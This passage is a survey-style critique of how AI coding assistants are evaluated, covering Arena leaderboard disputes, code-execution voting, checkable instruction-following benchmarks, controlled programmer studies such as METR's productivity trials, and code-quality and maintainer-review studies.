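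Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result, even if all the versions are equally good, because the top score probably owes something to luck. The size of this effect is disputed. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

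The critics also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the scores don't really differ because their margins of error overlap. Arena is right, but a company that could pick the higher score would still have gained four places.

Those two scores had margins of error of about 20 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of about 10. If 27 equally good versions were each measured with that error, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average through luck alone. With a standard error of 5, the best of 50 would be about 11 points too high, which matches Arena's figure. An extra 20 points raises an expected win rate from 50% to 53%, so this kind of luck can change the order of closely ranked models but cannot make a weak model look strong.

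If the versions really differ, a company that tests 27 of them learns which one voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. For code, this benefit depends on whether voters prefer code that works.

The two sides also disagreed about who receives the data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it. Arena accused the critics of understating the share for open models as 8.8%, when the official figure was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about what counts as open. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and the critics attribute another 29.7% to models with public weights, for a total of 38.6%.

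Arena has since adopted some of the changes its critics proposed. Since September 2025, it has labelled the scores of models it tested anonymously "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. Arena also has a growing commercial interest in the platform's reputation; in 2026, it reported annualised revenue of $100 million.

### Letting voters run the code

Style control and fairer sampling do not help voters who cannot tell whether the code works. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built BigCodeArena, a platform that runs both programs and shows the results next to the code. Voters can click through a web page, play a game, or edit the code and run it again. As in Copilot Arena, both results appear at the same time.

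The platform supports ten programming languages and eight environments for web pages, games, diagrams and ordinary scripts. Over five months in 2025, it recorded 14,123 conversations from more than 500 IP addresses. Zhuo and colleagues kept only the conversations in which the user had sent at least two messages and run the code, which left 4,731 votes on ten models. Some of these votes came from 15 volunteer experts whom the team had recruited and given guidelines.

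OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini ranked highest, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o, o1 and two Gemini 2.0 models came next, and Llama 3.3 70B and two Qwen 2.5 models came last. The order stayed much the same when the team compared only programs in the same environment or the same language. Programmers in Copilot Arena, who voted without running any code, had also ranked Qwen 2.5 Coder near the bottom.

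Zhuo and colleagues argue that people should often change their minds about code after running it, and give the example of two photo galleries whose code looks equally plausible, though one displays badly. But they did not have people judge the same pairs with and without running them, so their study does not show how often people do change their minds. They tested AI judges instead, comparing predictions of the human vote made from the code alone with predictions made from the code plus its output, including screenshots.

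Of 15 AI judges, 13 predicted the votes better when given the programs' output. GPT-4o rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, and the best judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rose from 58.7% to 66.2%. Two versions of InternVL3 got worse, one falling from 57.3% to 46.8%. Since the voters had seen the programs run, a judge with the same information should agree with them more often. The improvement suggests that the output influenced the votes, but not that it made them more accurate. Voters can also miss a fault in an attractive web page if they don't click on the faulty part.

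Arena's web development leaderboard has used a system called Code Arena since November 2025, in which models write files, run commands and produce a working site. According to LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, the ratings cover whether the site works, is clear and responsive, and matches the request. After more than 250,000 prompts, Arena concluded that one overall ranking was not enough, because a landing page and a physics simulation require different things of a model. These votes are a better guide to visible behaviour than votes on the text of the code, but they cover only web applications.

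### Thirty instructions that a program can check

In studying the votes, Zhong and colleagues suspected that tests miss whether the code follows the user's instructions about how to write it. To measure this without human judges, they compiled 30 instructions that a program can check.

Most of the instructions come from Ruff, a tool that checks Python code against more than 800 rules. The team merged overlapping rules, dropped those that apply only in rare situations, and added a few about explanations outside the code. They then tried the candidates on Gemini 2.5 Flash and removed any that it followed more than 90% of the time without losing correctness. The final set has five categories:

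| Category | Instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding style | 9 | Keep every line within 79 characters |
| Logic and code patterns | 9 | Use at most two branches in each function |
| Documentation | 6 | Describe each function in Google's format |
| Error handling | 4 | Use the standard name `OSError`, not its older aliases |
| Libraries | 2 | Handle files with `pathlib` instead of `os` |

The team added five instructions to each of 1,140 practical tasks from BigCodeBench and 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Claude 4 Opus picked relevant instructions that didn't conflict from a shuffled list and set details such as the maximum line length. Two of the researchers reviewed 500 of its choices and found no mistakes. Each model then received the instructions either all at once or one at a time, with a revision of its code after each one. The original tests measured correctness,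 and the checkers measured whether the code followed the instructions.

Models followed most individual instructions but usually not all five. When models received all the instructions at once on practical tasks, Claude 4 Opus did best, following 85.6% of the instructions and satisfying all five in 46.75% of tasks. That is close to the 46% expected if failures were independent (0.856⁵ ≈ 0.46). On contest problems, the best model, GPT-5, satisfied all five in 40.95%. Models did better when the instructions came one at a time, by 3 to 4.5 percentage points on practical tasks and about 8 on contest problems.

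Models were most likely to follow the first instruction in a list and the latest one in a conversation. Nearly all of the seven leading models followed the error-handling rules almost perfectly, but documentation was the weakest category for five of the seven on practical tasks.

### What added instructions cost

None of the instructions changes what the code should do, so a perfect programmer would pass as many tests with them as without them, but most models passed fewer. On practical tasks with five instructions, Zhong and colleagues report an average relative loss of 5.76% in one turn and 9.31% over several turns. Their detailed results average slightly more, 5.85% and 9.47%. The average model passed about 48% of the practical tasks without the instructions, so a 5.85% relative loss is just under three percentage points.

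The average hides large differences between models. The table shows relative losses with five instructions, and a negative number means the model passed more tests than before.

| Model | Practical, one turn | Practical, several turns | Contest, one turn | Contest, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | −2.08% | 3.78% | 8.96% | 2.34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.39% | 5.04% | 2.45% | 2.23% |
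| GPT-5 | 1.89% | 5.46% | 6.76% | 9.02% |
| o4 mini | 9.56% | 8.05% | 12.29% | 15.92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.99% | 11.62% | −12.80% | 12.75% |
| Average of all models | 5.85% | 9.47% | 6.61% | 9.88% |

In a single turn, Claude 4 Opus improved on practical tasks with any number of instructions from one to five, and GPT-4o mini did the same on contest problems. The paper's introduction therefore overstates the loss in correctness by describing it as affecting all models. Claude 4 Opus may have benefited from having chosen the instructions, although Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a similar mix of categories when tried in that role. Over several turns, however, every model lost some correctness by the fifth instruction. Four Gemini models scored nearly the same in each of five runs, so random variation explains little of the loss.

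The loss would probably not be the same size with ordinary instructions, because the screening removed those that were easy to follow and harmless to correctness. The remaining instructions were more likely to cause failures. Some failures may also come from the tests. Zhong and colleagues warn that the `pathlib` instruction can make correct code fail a test, because some tests replace Python's `open()` function with a stand-in that code using `pathlib` bypasses. Library instructions were only 2.2% of those on practical tasks, so this fault cannot account for much of the loss.

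### How well obedience predicts votes

To connect these scores with people's preferences, Zhong and colleagues compared them with Arena's coding ratings. They gave each model a combined score

α × IF + (1 − α) × Func

where IF is the share of single added instructions that the model obeyed and Func is its pass@1 on the original tasks. They then varied α from 0 to 1 and looked for the value at which the combined score correlated best with the ratings. On practical tasks the best weight on instructions was 0.4 for Pearson's correlation and 0.7 for Spearman's. They concluded that human preference reflects both qualities.

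The scores and ratings that they publish are enough to recalculate the correlations, using the style-controlled ratings:

| Tasks and type of correlation | Models | Tests alone | Instructions alone | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical, Pearson | 30 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Practical, Spearman | 30 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Contest, Pearson | 23 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The last column has a built-in advantage because the best mix can never do worse than the tests alone (a weight of 0) or the instructions alone (a weight of 1). Zhong and colleagues also chose the weight using the same models they used to judge it. Even random numbers, mixed in with the best possible weight, would on average raise the first 0.70 to about 0.71.

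The rise to 0.75 on practical tasks is larger than that, but it depends heavily on two models. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemma 3 12B have by far the lowest test scores and are also near the bottom of the ratings. Without them, the correlation drops from 0.66 to 0.46 for tests alone, from 0.70 to 0.63 for instructions, and from 0.75 to 0.65 for the best mix. On contest problems, the mix raises the correlation for tests alone by about 0.01, which is no more than chance could produce. The paper doesn't include a fairer check, which would choose the weight using these models and then apply it to newer ones.

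The evidence that instruction following predicts votes at all is firmer. The correlation is 0.70, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.85, and it holds without the two weak models. Instruction following also helps explain some of the mismatches between tests and votes. GPT-5 came 23rd of 30 on the practical tests, but seventh at following instructions and third with voters. Qwen 2.5 Coder came tenth on the tests, 24th on instructions and 29th with voters. DeepSeek V3 is a clear exception, because it tied for 27th on instructions but came ninth with voters.

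A model's score on these rules could predict votes even if voters didn't care about the rules. The people who voted on Arena never saw the 30 instructions, and few are likely to have counted the branches in a function. Newer and larger models tend to be better at most things, including following instructions, passing tests and pleasing voters, so a model's score on the rules may simply be a good indicator of its general ability. To test whether voters care about the rules themselves, researchers would need votes on pairs of answers that are equally correct but differ in how well they follow the rules.

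Zhong and colleagues suggested that users value correctness most in competitive programming and instruction following most in everyday work, because test scores predicted the ratings better than instruction-following scores did on contest problems, and the reverse held on practical tasks. But both comparisons use the same overall coding ratings. Nobody split the votes by type of task, so the difference must come from the benchmarks or the set of models, not from the voters. One likely reason is that the contest scores range from 22% to 85%, which ranks the models more reliably than the practical scores, most of which fall between 44% and 53%.

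### What checkable rules leave out

The rules cover instructions that are already precise, but programmers do much of their work with an assistant before their instructions are precise. A style checker could not be used to determine whether an assistant had correctly guessed the meaning of "remove", the one-word request in EDIT-Bench. A request to make code beautiful is no easier to check, although voters may have firm opinions about the result.

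A program can also satisfy a rule and miss its purpose. The documentation checker confirms that a description follows Google's format, but the description can still be wrong. A limit of two branches per function is meant to keep code simple, but a model can meet it by splitting one clear decision across four small functions. Zhong and colleagues say their checkers cannot assess interface design, maintainability or elegance.

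Zhong and colleagues' tasks are also single Python functions with no surrounding project. In a real codebase, an assistant has to notice unstated conventions, such as which function opens the database, and leave unrelated code alone. Zhong and colleagues chose short tasks partly because most of Arena's coding votes concern snippets or single files. Arena's ratings therefore also contain little information about these skills.

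## Controlled studies of programmers' judgement

A vote for one of two programs doesn't record why the voter chose it. The voter may have expected it to be correct, expected it to save effort even if it needed fixing, or simply liked how it was written. Controlled studies can partly separate these reasons because the researchers set the tasks and then check the code or time the work. Several of the main studies used models from 2022 to 2024, so their scores for particular models are out of date, but their findings about people's judgement should be less so.

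### Recognising the better program

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, tested how well developers can tell which of two programs is better. Their benchmark, CodePrefBench, has 1,364 pairs of programs, and objective checks had already determined the better program in 1,219 of them. For correctness, the team paired a human-written solution with a model's solution that had failed a thorough set of tests. For efficiency, they counted the processor instructions each program used. For security, they had GPT-4o repair code that automatic analysers had flagged as vulnerable, then ran the analysers again to confirm the repair.

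Eighteen developers took part, nearly all with more than two years of programming experience. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided. A right choice earned one point and an undecided pair half a point, so the published scores mix correct answers with ties. The share of undecided pairs, which Liu and colleagues also report, makes it possible to separate the two:

| Criterion | Pairs | Published score | Right | Undecided | Wrong | Right when decided |
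|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 352 | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 78% |
| Security | 207 | 59.7% | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 87% |

The developers rarely preferred a program that didn't work, but they chose the slower program far more often, in about a fifth of the efficiency pairs. They saw no difference in three quarters of the security pairs and were usually right about the rest, although that leaves only about 54 pairs. Their security score was little better than chance because they so often saw no difference, and if voters can't see a security flaw, their votes will depend on something else.

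The 84.9% result for correctness may overstate how well developers judge it. People wrote all the correct programs and a model wrote all the incorrect ones, so the developers could have relied on differences in style. They also spent an average of 6.8 minutes on each correctness pair and about 9 minutes on each pair for the other two criteria, while the median vote in Copilot Arena took 7 seconds. Inline completions are shorter and easier to judge, but given so little time, 84.9% is probably closer to an upper limit for votes in the editor than to a typical result.

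Collecting three judgements per pair took 23.4 minutes of people's time and cost about $6.10, even at California's minimum wage. The developers' confidence was a poor guide to how well they did. None of them reported low confidence on any criterion, and "very high" confidence was more common for security (19.2%) than for efficiency (11.3%), even though they scored much better on efficiency.

In 2024, AI judges had the opposite strengths to the developers. The best scored 68.9% on correctness, far below the developers, but 99.5% on security. Models have since improved so much at programming that the developers' lead on correctness may well be gone.

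### Choices without a right answer

The other 145 pairs come closest to measuring taste. Liu and colleagues took 309 tasks from two coding benchmarks, had one model write eight solutions to each, and picked the two whose text differed most. Three developers then said which one they would use, or skipped the pair if they saw no difference. The team kept the 47% of pairs on which the developers' choices did not conflict.

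The programs in a pair could also differ in correctness, so these choices do not reflect taste alone. Still, for more than half of the tasks, three developers with unlimited time did not reach a clear shared preference. The best AI judge agreed with the developers on only 71.7% of the remaining pairs. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to pairs in which each program has different advantages, making either choice reasonable.

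Such disagreement matters for rankings, because a different group of voters could produce a different order without anyone making a mistake.

### Broken code that saves work

Programmers can also have good reason to choose code they know is wrong. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) recruited 49 professional programmers at a large technology company to rate code that five early models had written for HumanEval problems. The researchers analysed 46 participants' ratings of 290 programs.

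Participants saw each model-written program alongside the task, its tests and a correct reference solution. They first judged whether the two solutions did the same thing, without knowing which was the model's. They then learned which was which, and rated how useful the model's code would be as a starting point and how much effort it would take to fix.

Participants found 75 of the 77 programs that passed the tests at least somewhat useful. They said the same of 90 (42%) of the 213 that failed. One failing program, meant to count even and odd digits, only needed a call to `abs`, the function that removes a minus sign. Usefulness correlated more strongly with how little effort the code would take to fix (0.94) than with perceived correctness (0.87). Dibia and colleagues concluded that programmers value saved effort at least as much as accuracy.

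The study probably overstates how useful broken code is in practice. Participants had the correct solution in front of them, so they could see what was wrong. A programmer at work has to notice that the code is broken and then find the fault. The 42% is also not an estimate for everyday use, because the team chose many problems on which the tests disagreed with a measure of similarity to the reference solution. Since participants rated usefulness and effort one after the other, with the same information, some of the 0.94 may come from people keeping their two answers consistent.

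Dibia and colleagues wanted a score that gives partial credit for code that is nearly right. They measured similarity as

similarity = 1 − (character edits needed to reach the reference) / (length of the longer program)

and combined it with the test result, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

combined score = min(1, test result + similarity)

Suppose the reference solution has 100 characters and a slightly shorter program needs 10 edits to match it, giving a similarity of 0.90. If the program fails the tests, its pass@1 score is 0, but its combined score is 0.90. A program that passes always scores 1, however different it looks from the reference.

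The combined score correlated at 0.70 with rated usefulness, compared with about 0.62 for tests alone and 0.48 for similarity alone. Similarity predicted the effort to fix the code less well than tests did, even though it counts edits. One likely reason is that finding a fault can take much longer than typing the correction. The combined score gives every passing program the same mark, so it is of little use for models that pass nearly all of a benchmark's tests.

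### Accepted suggestions and time saved

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how long programmers took with different assistants, whereas Dibia and colleagues measured the effort programmers expected to save. Its 243 participants, 80% of them computer science students, had 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could. The 17 tasks included algorithm problems, data manipulation and changes to existing code. Each participant had either no AI or one of seven models, three offering inline completions and four offering chat. The models did not see the task descriptions, so participants had to explain what they wanted.

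Participants without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. The table combines the completion and chat versions of the three models that came in both forms:

| Model | Change in time per task | Completions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama 34B | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |

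CodeLlama 34B seemed to save participants over a minute per task, but they accepted fewer of its suggestions and rated it lower than the smaller CodeLlama model, which saved no time. Mozannar and colleagues concluded that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance.

Their data are too limited to support so general a conclusion. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure, so the whole mismatch comes from the order of the two CodeLlama models. The difference between their acceptance rates could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19), and the differences in copied replies were not significant either. Only GPT-3.5 saved a statistically significant amount of time compared with having no AI (p = 0.04). With only three models, the rank correlation of 0.5 between time saved and acceptance is almost uninformative.

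The participants' complaints better explain how preference and performance can diverge. Of those who commented on CodeLlama 34B's completions, 54% said the model lacked context, compared with 32% for CodeLlama 7B and 28% for GPT-3.5. Some of CodeLlama 34B's suggestions were in the wrong programming language. Programmers can dismiss an irrelevant suggestion quickly, so many bad suggestions may annoy them more than they slow them down. In chat, CodeLlama 34B took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the other two models, and participants complained about the wait although it had no significant effect on their performance.

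Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted code remained unchanged after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama 34B survived more often than those from CodeLlama 7B, which matches the time savings. Chi and colleagues later proposed this kind of tracking for Copilot Arena. The measure is promising because programmers often accept a suggestion just to read it properly and then delete it, but the evidence comes from only three models.

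Benchmark scores predicted the time savings only roughly. In chat, CodeLlama 34B scored 19% higher than CodeLlama 7B on HumanEval, and participants completed tasks 22.8% faster with it. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B, but participants were only 8.3% faster with it, with a 95% interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. Participants using GPT-4o, which the team added later and without random assignment, were not significantly faster than those using GPT-3.5. Mozannar and colleagues took this as a sign that gains on benchmarks may eventually stop helping programmers, but the wide interval for GPT-3.5 is also consistent with a substantial gain. No model significantly increased the number of tasks participants completed in the 35 minutes they had.

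The type of task may matter as much as the model. With AI, participants took 26.3% less time manipulating data and 17.1% less time changing existing code, but 11.4% more time solving algorithm problems, which came from HumanEval.

### Feeling faster and being faster

Short tasks with students might not reveal much about professional work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks on their own projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). They had worked on these projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude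 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%.

A simple comparison of average times gives an even larger slowdown of 34%, but by chance the tasks with AI were slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

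log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + error

T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time the task would take without AI. The constants α and δ describe how actual times relate to those forecasts. The proportional change in time is exp(β) − 1, so a slowdown of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

The developers reported their own times, but measuring the length of their screen recordings gave nearly the same result. Although they misjudged the effect of AI, they predicted how long a task would take reasonably well, and their forecasts had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times.

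A developer who works with AI spends less time writing code and more time writing prompts, waiting and checking. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to its code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded everything and wrote the solution by hand.

Even so, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial. They may have continued because they wrongly believed it made them faster, but some said that working with AI took less effort, while another noticed no difference. Becker and colleagues could not determine how much perceived effort mattered. If the work really was easier, a developer could sensibly prefer a slower tool. "Saved effort" can therefore mean less time or less strain, and a developer's choice to keep using a tool doesn't show which of the two it provided.

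The slowdown found in the first trial is now out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

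METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. This is strong evidence that developers like having AI, but weaker evidence about speed, since the developers in the first trial had also liked it.

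An outside reanalysis suggests that developers have some sense of where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Workers surveyed in 2026 reported much larger gains. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April. By their median estimates, they worked three times as fast with AI, but their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Part of the difference may come from extra work that is quick with AI but not very important, such as a dashboard that nobody would have built by hand. METR's staff, who knew about the error in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of value.

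Logs do not always show whether developers are right about their own productivity. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the developers surveyed said that AI tools had made them more productive, and the logs showed AI users typing more characters each month, but more code is not necessarily more useful work. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its own staff to estimate that a coding agent made their tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster, and called this a soft upper limit on the real benefit.

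### Having AI and choosing between models

METR's two trials compared working with AI to working without it, whereas leaderboard votes compare one model with another. A developer could overestimate the benefit of AI by 40 percentage points and still choose the better of two models, as long as the error was about the same for both. The gap between felt and measured speed is therefore reason to doubt programmers' estimates of how much an assistant helps, but it doesn't show that they rank assistants wrongly.

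Comparing models requires a different experiment, which METR piloted in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a language model, and were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. This large difference between two strong models counts against the idea that better models had stopped helping people by 2024, although it comes from a single task.

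Each participant in the pilot used only one model, as in *The RealHumanEval*, so nobody could compare two models from experience. Testing whether programmers choose the model that helps them more would require each person to use two models on similar tasks and state a preference before seeing their task completion times.

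## Readability and maintainability in code measures, expert ratings and reviews

The programmers in these studies mostly judged code for their immediate task. Readability and maintainability matter later, often to someone who has to understand and change code they did not write. Researchers have assessed these qualities by computing scores from the code, asking experts which of two versions they prefer, asking maintainers whether they would merge a patch, and giving finished code to someone else to extend. Only the last approach directly measures how easy the code is to change.

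### Complexity, nesting and code smells

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. For a single function, it is usually the number of decision points, such as `if` and `while`, plus one. Nesting depth is how many of these structures sit inside one another. The two can differ, as in these versions of a function that calculates a shipping fee:

```python
def shipping(order):
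    if order.paid:
        if order.items:
            if order.country == "NO":
                return 0
            return 50
    return None
```

```python
def shipping(order):
    if not order.paid:
        return None
    if not order.items:
        return None
    if order.country == "NO":
        return 0
    return 50
```

Both versions return the same results. Each has three conditions, which gives it a complexity of 4. The first has a nesting depth of 3, so a reader has to keep all three conditions in mind at once. The second has a depth of 1, so the reader can deal with them one at a time.

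A code smell is a pattern, such as duplicated code or a function with too many paths, that programmers usually want to rewrite because it makes code harder to understand or extend. Automatic tools can find many smells, but they have trouble judging whether the code's meaning is clear. The online shop's `customers_in` function has one loop and one condition, so its complexity is only 3 and it would score well, even though a reader couldn't tell what its column numbers stand for.

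### Whether correct code is also simple code

Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad (2026) used such measures in *Benchmarking the Titans* to test whether correctness and quality go together. They had four models solve 85 HumanEval tasks in C#, producing 340 solutions. Each solution received a quality score from 0 to 100, the average of five equally weighted parts. Four were correctness, complexity, nesting and naming style. The paper describes the fifth as performance in one place and as "professionalism" (documentation and checks for missing values) in another.

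Across the 340 solutions, the correlation between correctness and composite quality was 0.075. Ghalandarian and colleagues concluded that the two are independent and that pass@k rankings do not indicate code quality. But 324 of the solutions passed every test, so the correlation depends almost entirely on the other 16. The correlation could be quite different on harder tasks, where models fail more often.

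The composite also includes correctness, so a completely wrong solution automatically loses 20 points. This affects another of the study's findings, that GPT-4's quality "collapses" from 39.5 to 22.4 when it fails. Its six failed solutions met about half of their test conditions on average. If correctness points are proportional to the share of conditions met, the loss of those points alone would account for about 10 points of the 17-point drop.

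The claim about rankings is weaker still:

| Model | Correctness | Composite quality | Complexity | Nesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.53% | 40.05 | 4.12 | 1.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.32% | 37.69 | 2.47 | 1.13 |
| Grok 3 | 97.98% | 40.80 | 3.53 | 1.41 |
| GPT-4 | 96.37% | 38.31 | 5.16 | 1.68 |

Ghalandarian and colleagues describe the models' ranking by quality as a complete reversal of their ranking by correctness. However, the rank correlation between the two is 0, and a complete reversal would give −1. Even a complete reversal would be weak evidence with only four models, since two unrelated rankings would match or reverse perfectly one time in 12. The top three models are also less than one task apart on correctness.

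The correlation of 0.075 can't support the claim either, because it compares individual solutions rather than models. A model's failed solutions could be as tidy as its successful ones even if the models that fail least often also write the tidiest code.

The ranking also depends on what counts as quality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the simplest and least nested code but had the lowest composite score. If the models were ranked by complexity alone, the rank correlation with correctness would be 0.4.

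The study shows that tests don't measure how code is structured. Nearly all of GPT-4's and Claude's solutions passed, but GPT-4's code was about twice as complex on average. Much of the complexity came from the tasks, since any two models' complexity scores on the same tasks correlated at 0.63 to 0.69. Complexity comparisons are therefore fair only when the models have done the same tasks.

### How far experts agree

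A lower complexity score is of little use if programmers don't prefer the result. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) asked 73 people with a software background and a computer science degree to compare 2,944 pairs of Python snippets. The snippets in a pair solve the same problem but differ in commenting, modularity (how far the code is split into separate functions), complexity or readability. "Complexity" here means how running time and memory use grow with input size, so it is closer to efficiency than to cyclomatic complexity.

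Three experts rated each pair of code snippets from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no neutral option. One pair contained the same Fibonacci function with few comments and with many. One expert gave it a 5, strongly preferring many comments, and the other two gave it a 1. The differences between the three ratings are 4, 4 and 0, an average of 2.67.

Mokhova and colleagues averaged these differences over all pairs. If the experts had picked ratings at random, with all six equally likely, the average would be 35/18, or about 1.94. The actual figures are not far below that:

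| Difference between snippets | Pairs | Average difference between experts | Reduction from random ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenting | 765 | 1.93 | 1% |
| Modularity | 706 | 1.81 | 7% |
| Complexity | 1,030 | 1.67 | 14% |
| Readability | 442 | 1.49 | 23% |
| All | 2,944 | 1.74 | 11% |

The last column is only a rough guide to agreement. Even unrelated ratings would differ by less than 1.94 if experts mostly used the middle of the scale, and by more if they mostly used the ends. Mokhova and colleagues chose not to report a standard measure of agreement, reasoning that subjective preferences have no correct answer.

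These ratings give little support to the idea that developers share a single preference, least of all about comments. Raters agreed little even on complexity, where one solution is often more efficient. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that developers chose the slower program in about a fifth of pairs.

The experts may disagree because they have stable but different tastes, or because each expert's ratings are erratic. If their tastes differ, there are several developer preferences, and an average of them may suit few people. If their ratings are erratic, much of the data is noise. Each expert rated roughly 90 or 180 pairs, which should be enough to check whether the same person reliably prefers more comments.

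Preferences may also depend on the project. In a separate survey by Mokhova and colleagues, 25 engineers said company and project requirements influence how much all four properties matter. The same programmer might want many comments in a shared library and almost none in a throwaway script, but the rated snippets had no surrounding project.

If half of a leaderboard's voters like heavy commenting and half dislike it, their preferences largely cancel out. A team with firm conventions may therefore learn more from SWE-IF's style checks, which measure a model's ability to follow such conventions, than from the model's average popularity.

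### AI judges of coding taste

Mokhova and colleagues also had five language models rate the same pairs and measured how far each rating was from the experts' mean. Qwen3-Coder-30B came closest, with an average distance of 1.25, and GPT-5 mini was second to last at 1.85.

These distances are not comparable with the experts' 1.74, although the numbers are similar. A rating is usually closer to the mean of several ratings than to the individual ratings. In the Fibonacci example, the mean is 2.33, so a model that answers 2 is only 0.33 away, even though no expert gave a 2.

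GPT-5 mini matched the experts' overall distribution of ratings best, while most of the other judges chose the ends of the scale far too often. But GPT-5 mini often disagreed with the experts about particular pairs of programs. A judge can therefore have a realistic overall distribution of ratings and still predict poorly which of two programs a developer would choose.

The models were also inconsistent. Mokhova and colleagues had 13 of them choose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then between two snippets that matched those descriptions. In the basic version of the test, GPT-5 mini chose the snippet that matched the description it had chosen only 25% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Flash 35%, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Some smaller models scored 90% or more, but only because they nearly always picked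 the option in the same position.

### Whether maintainers would merge the code

Maintainers judge code for a particular project, so they have context that isolated snippets lack. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. Two maintain scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one maintains Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one maintains pytest (a testing tool).

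The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub and either accepted each one or requested changes. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written a patch, although they may sometimes have guessed. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68 to allow for this strictness, so a merge rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%.

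The adjusted merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, and the unadjusted rate averaged 34.9 points below it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%. Maintainers accepted about 39% of the agents' patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human patches.

The adjustment adds uncertainty that METR's margins of error leave out. With 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 15 and 29 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Since pytest had only one reviewer, it is impossible to tell whether the project's standards or the reviewer's own were strict.

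METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. Maintainers checked 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found valid ones for only one issue. However, OpenAI's audit found many unfair tests among the benchmark's hardest tasks, so the real gap may be somewhat smaller.

### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or its code was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that many of the rejections were for functional errors. Part of the gap therefore comes from incorrect patches that better tests would have caught, like the ones Yu and colleagues exposed, and not from poor readability or maintainability.

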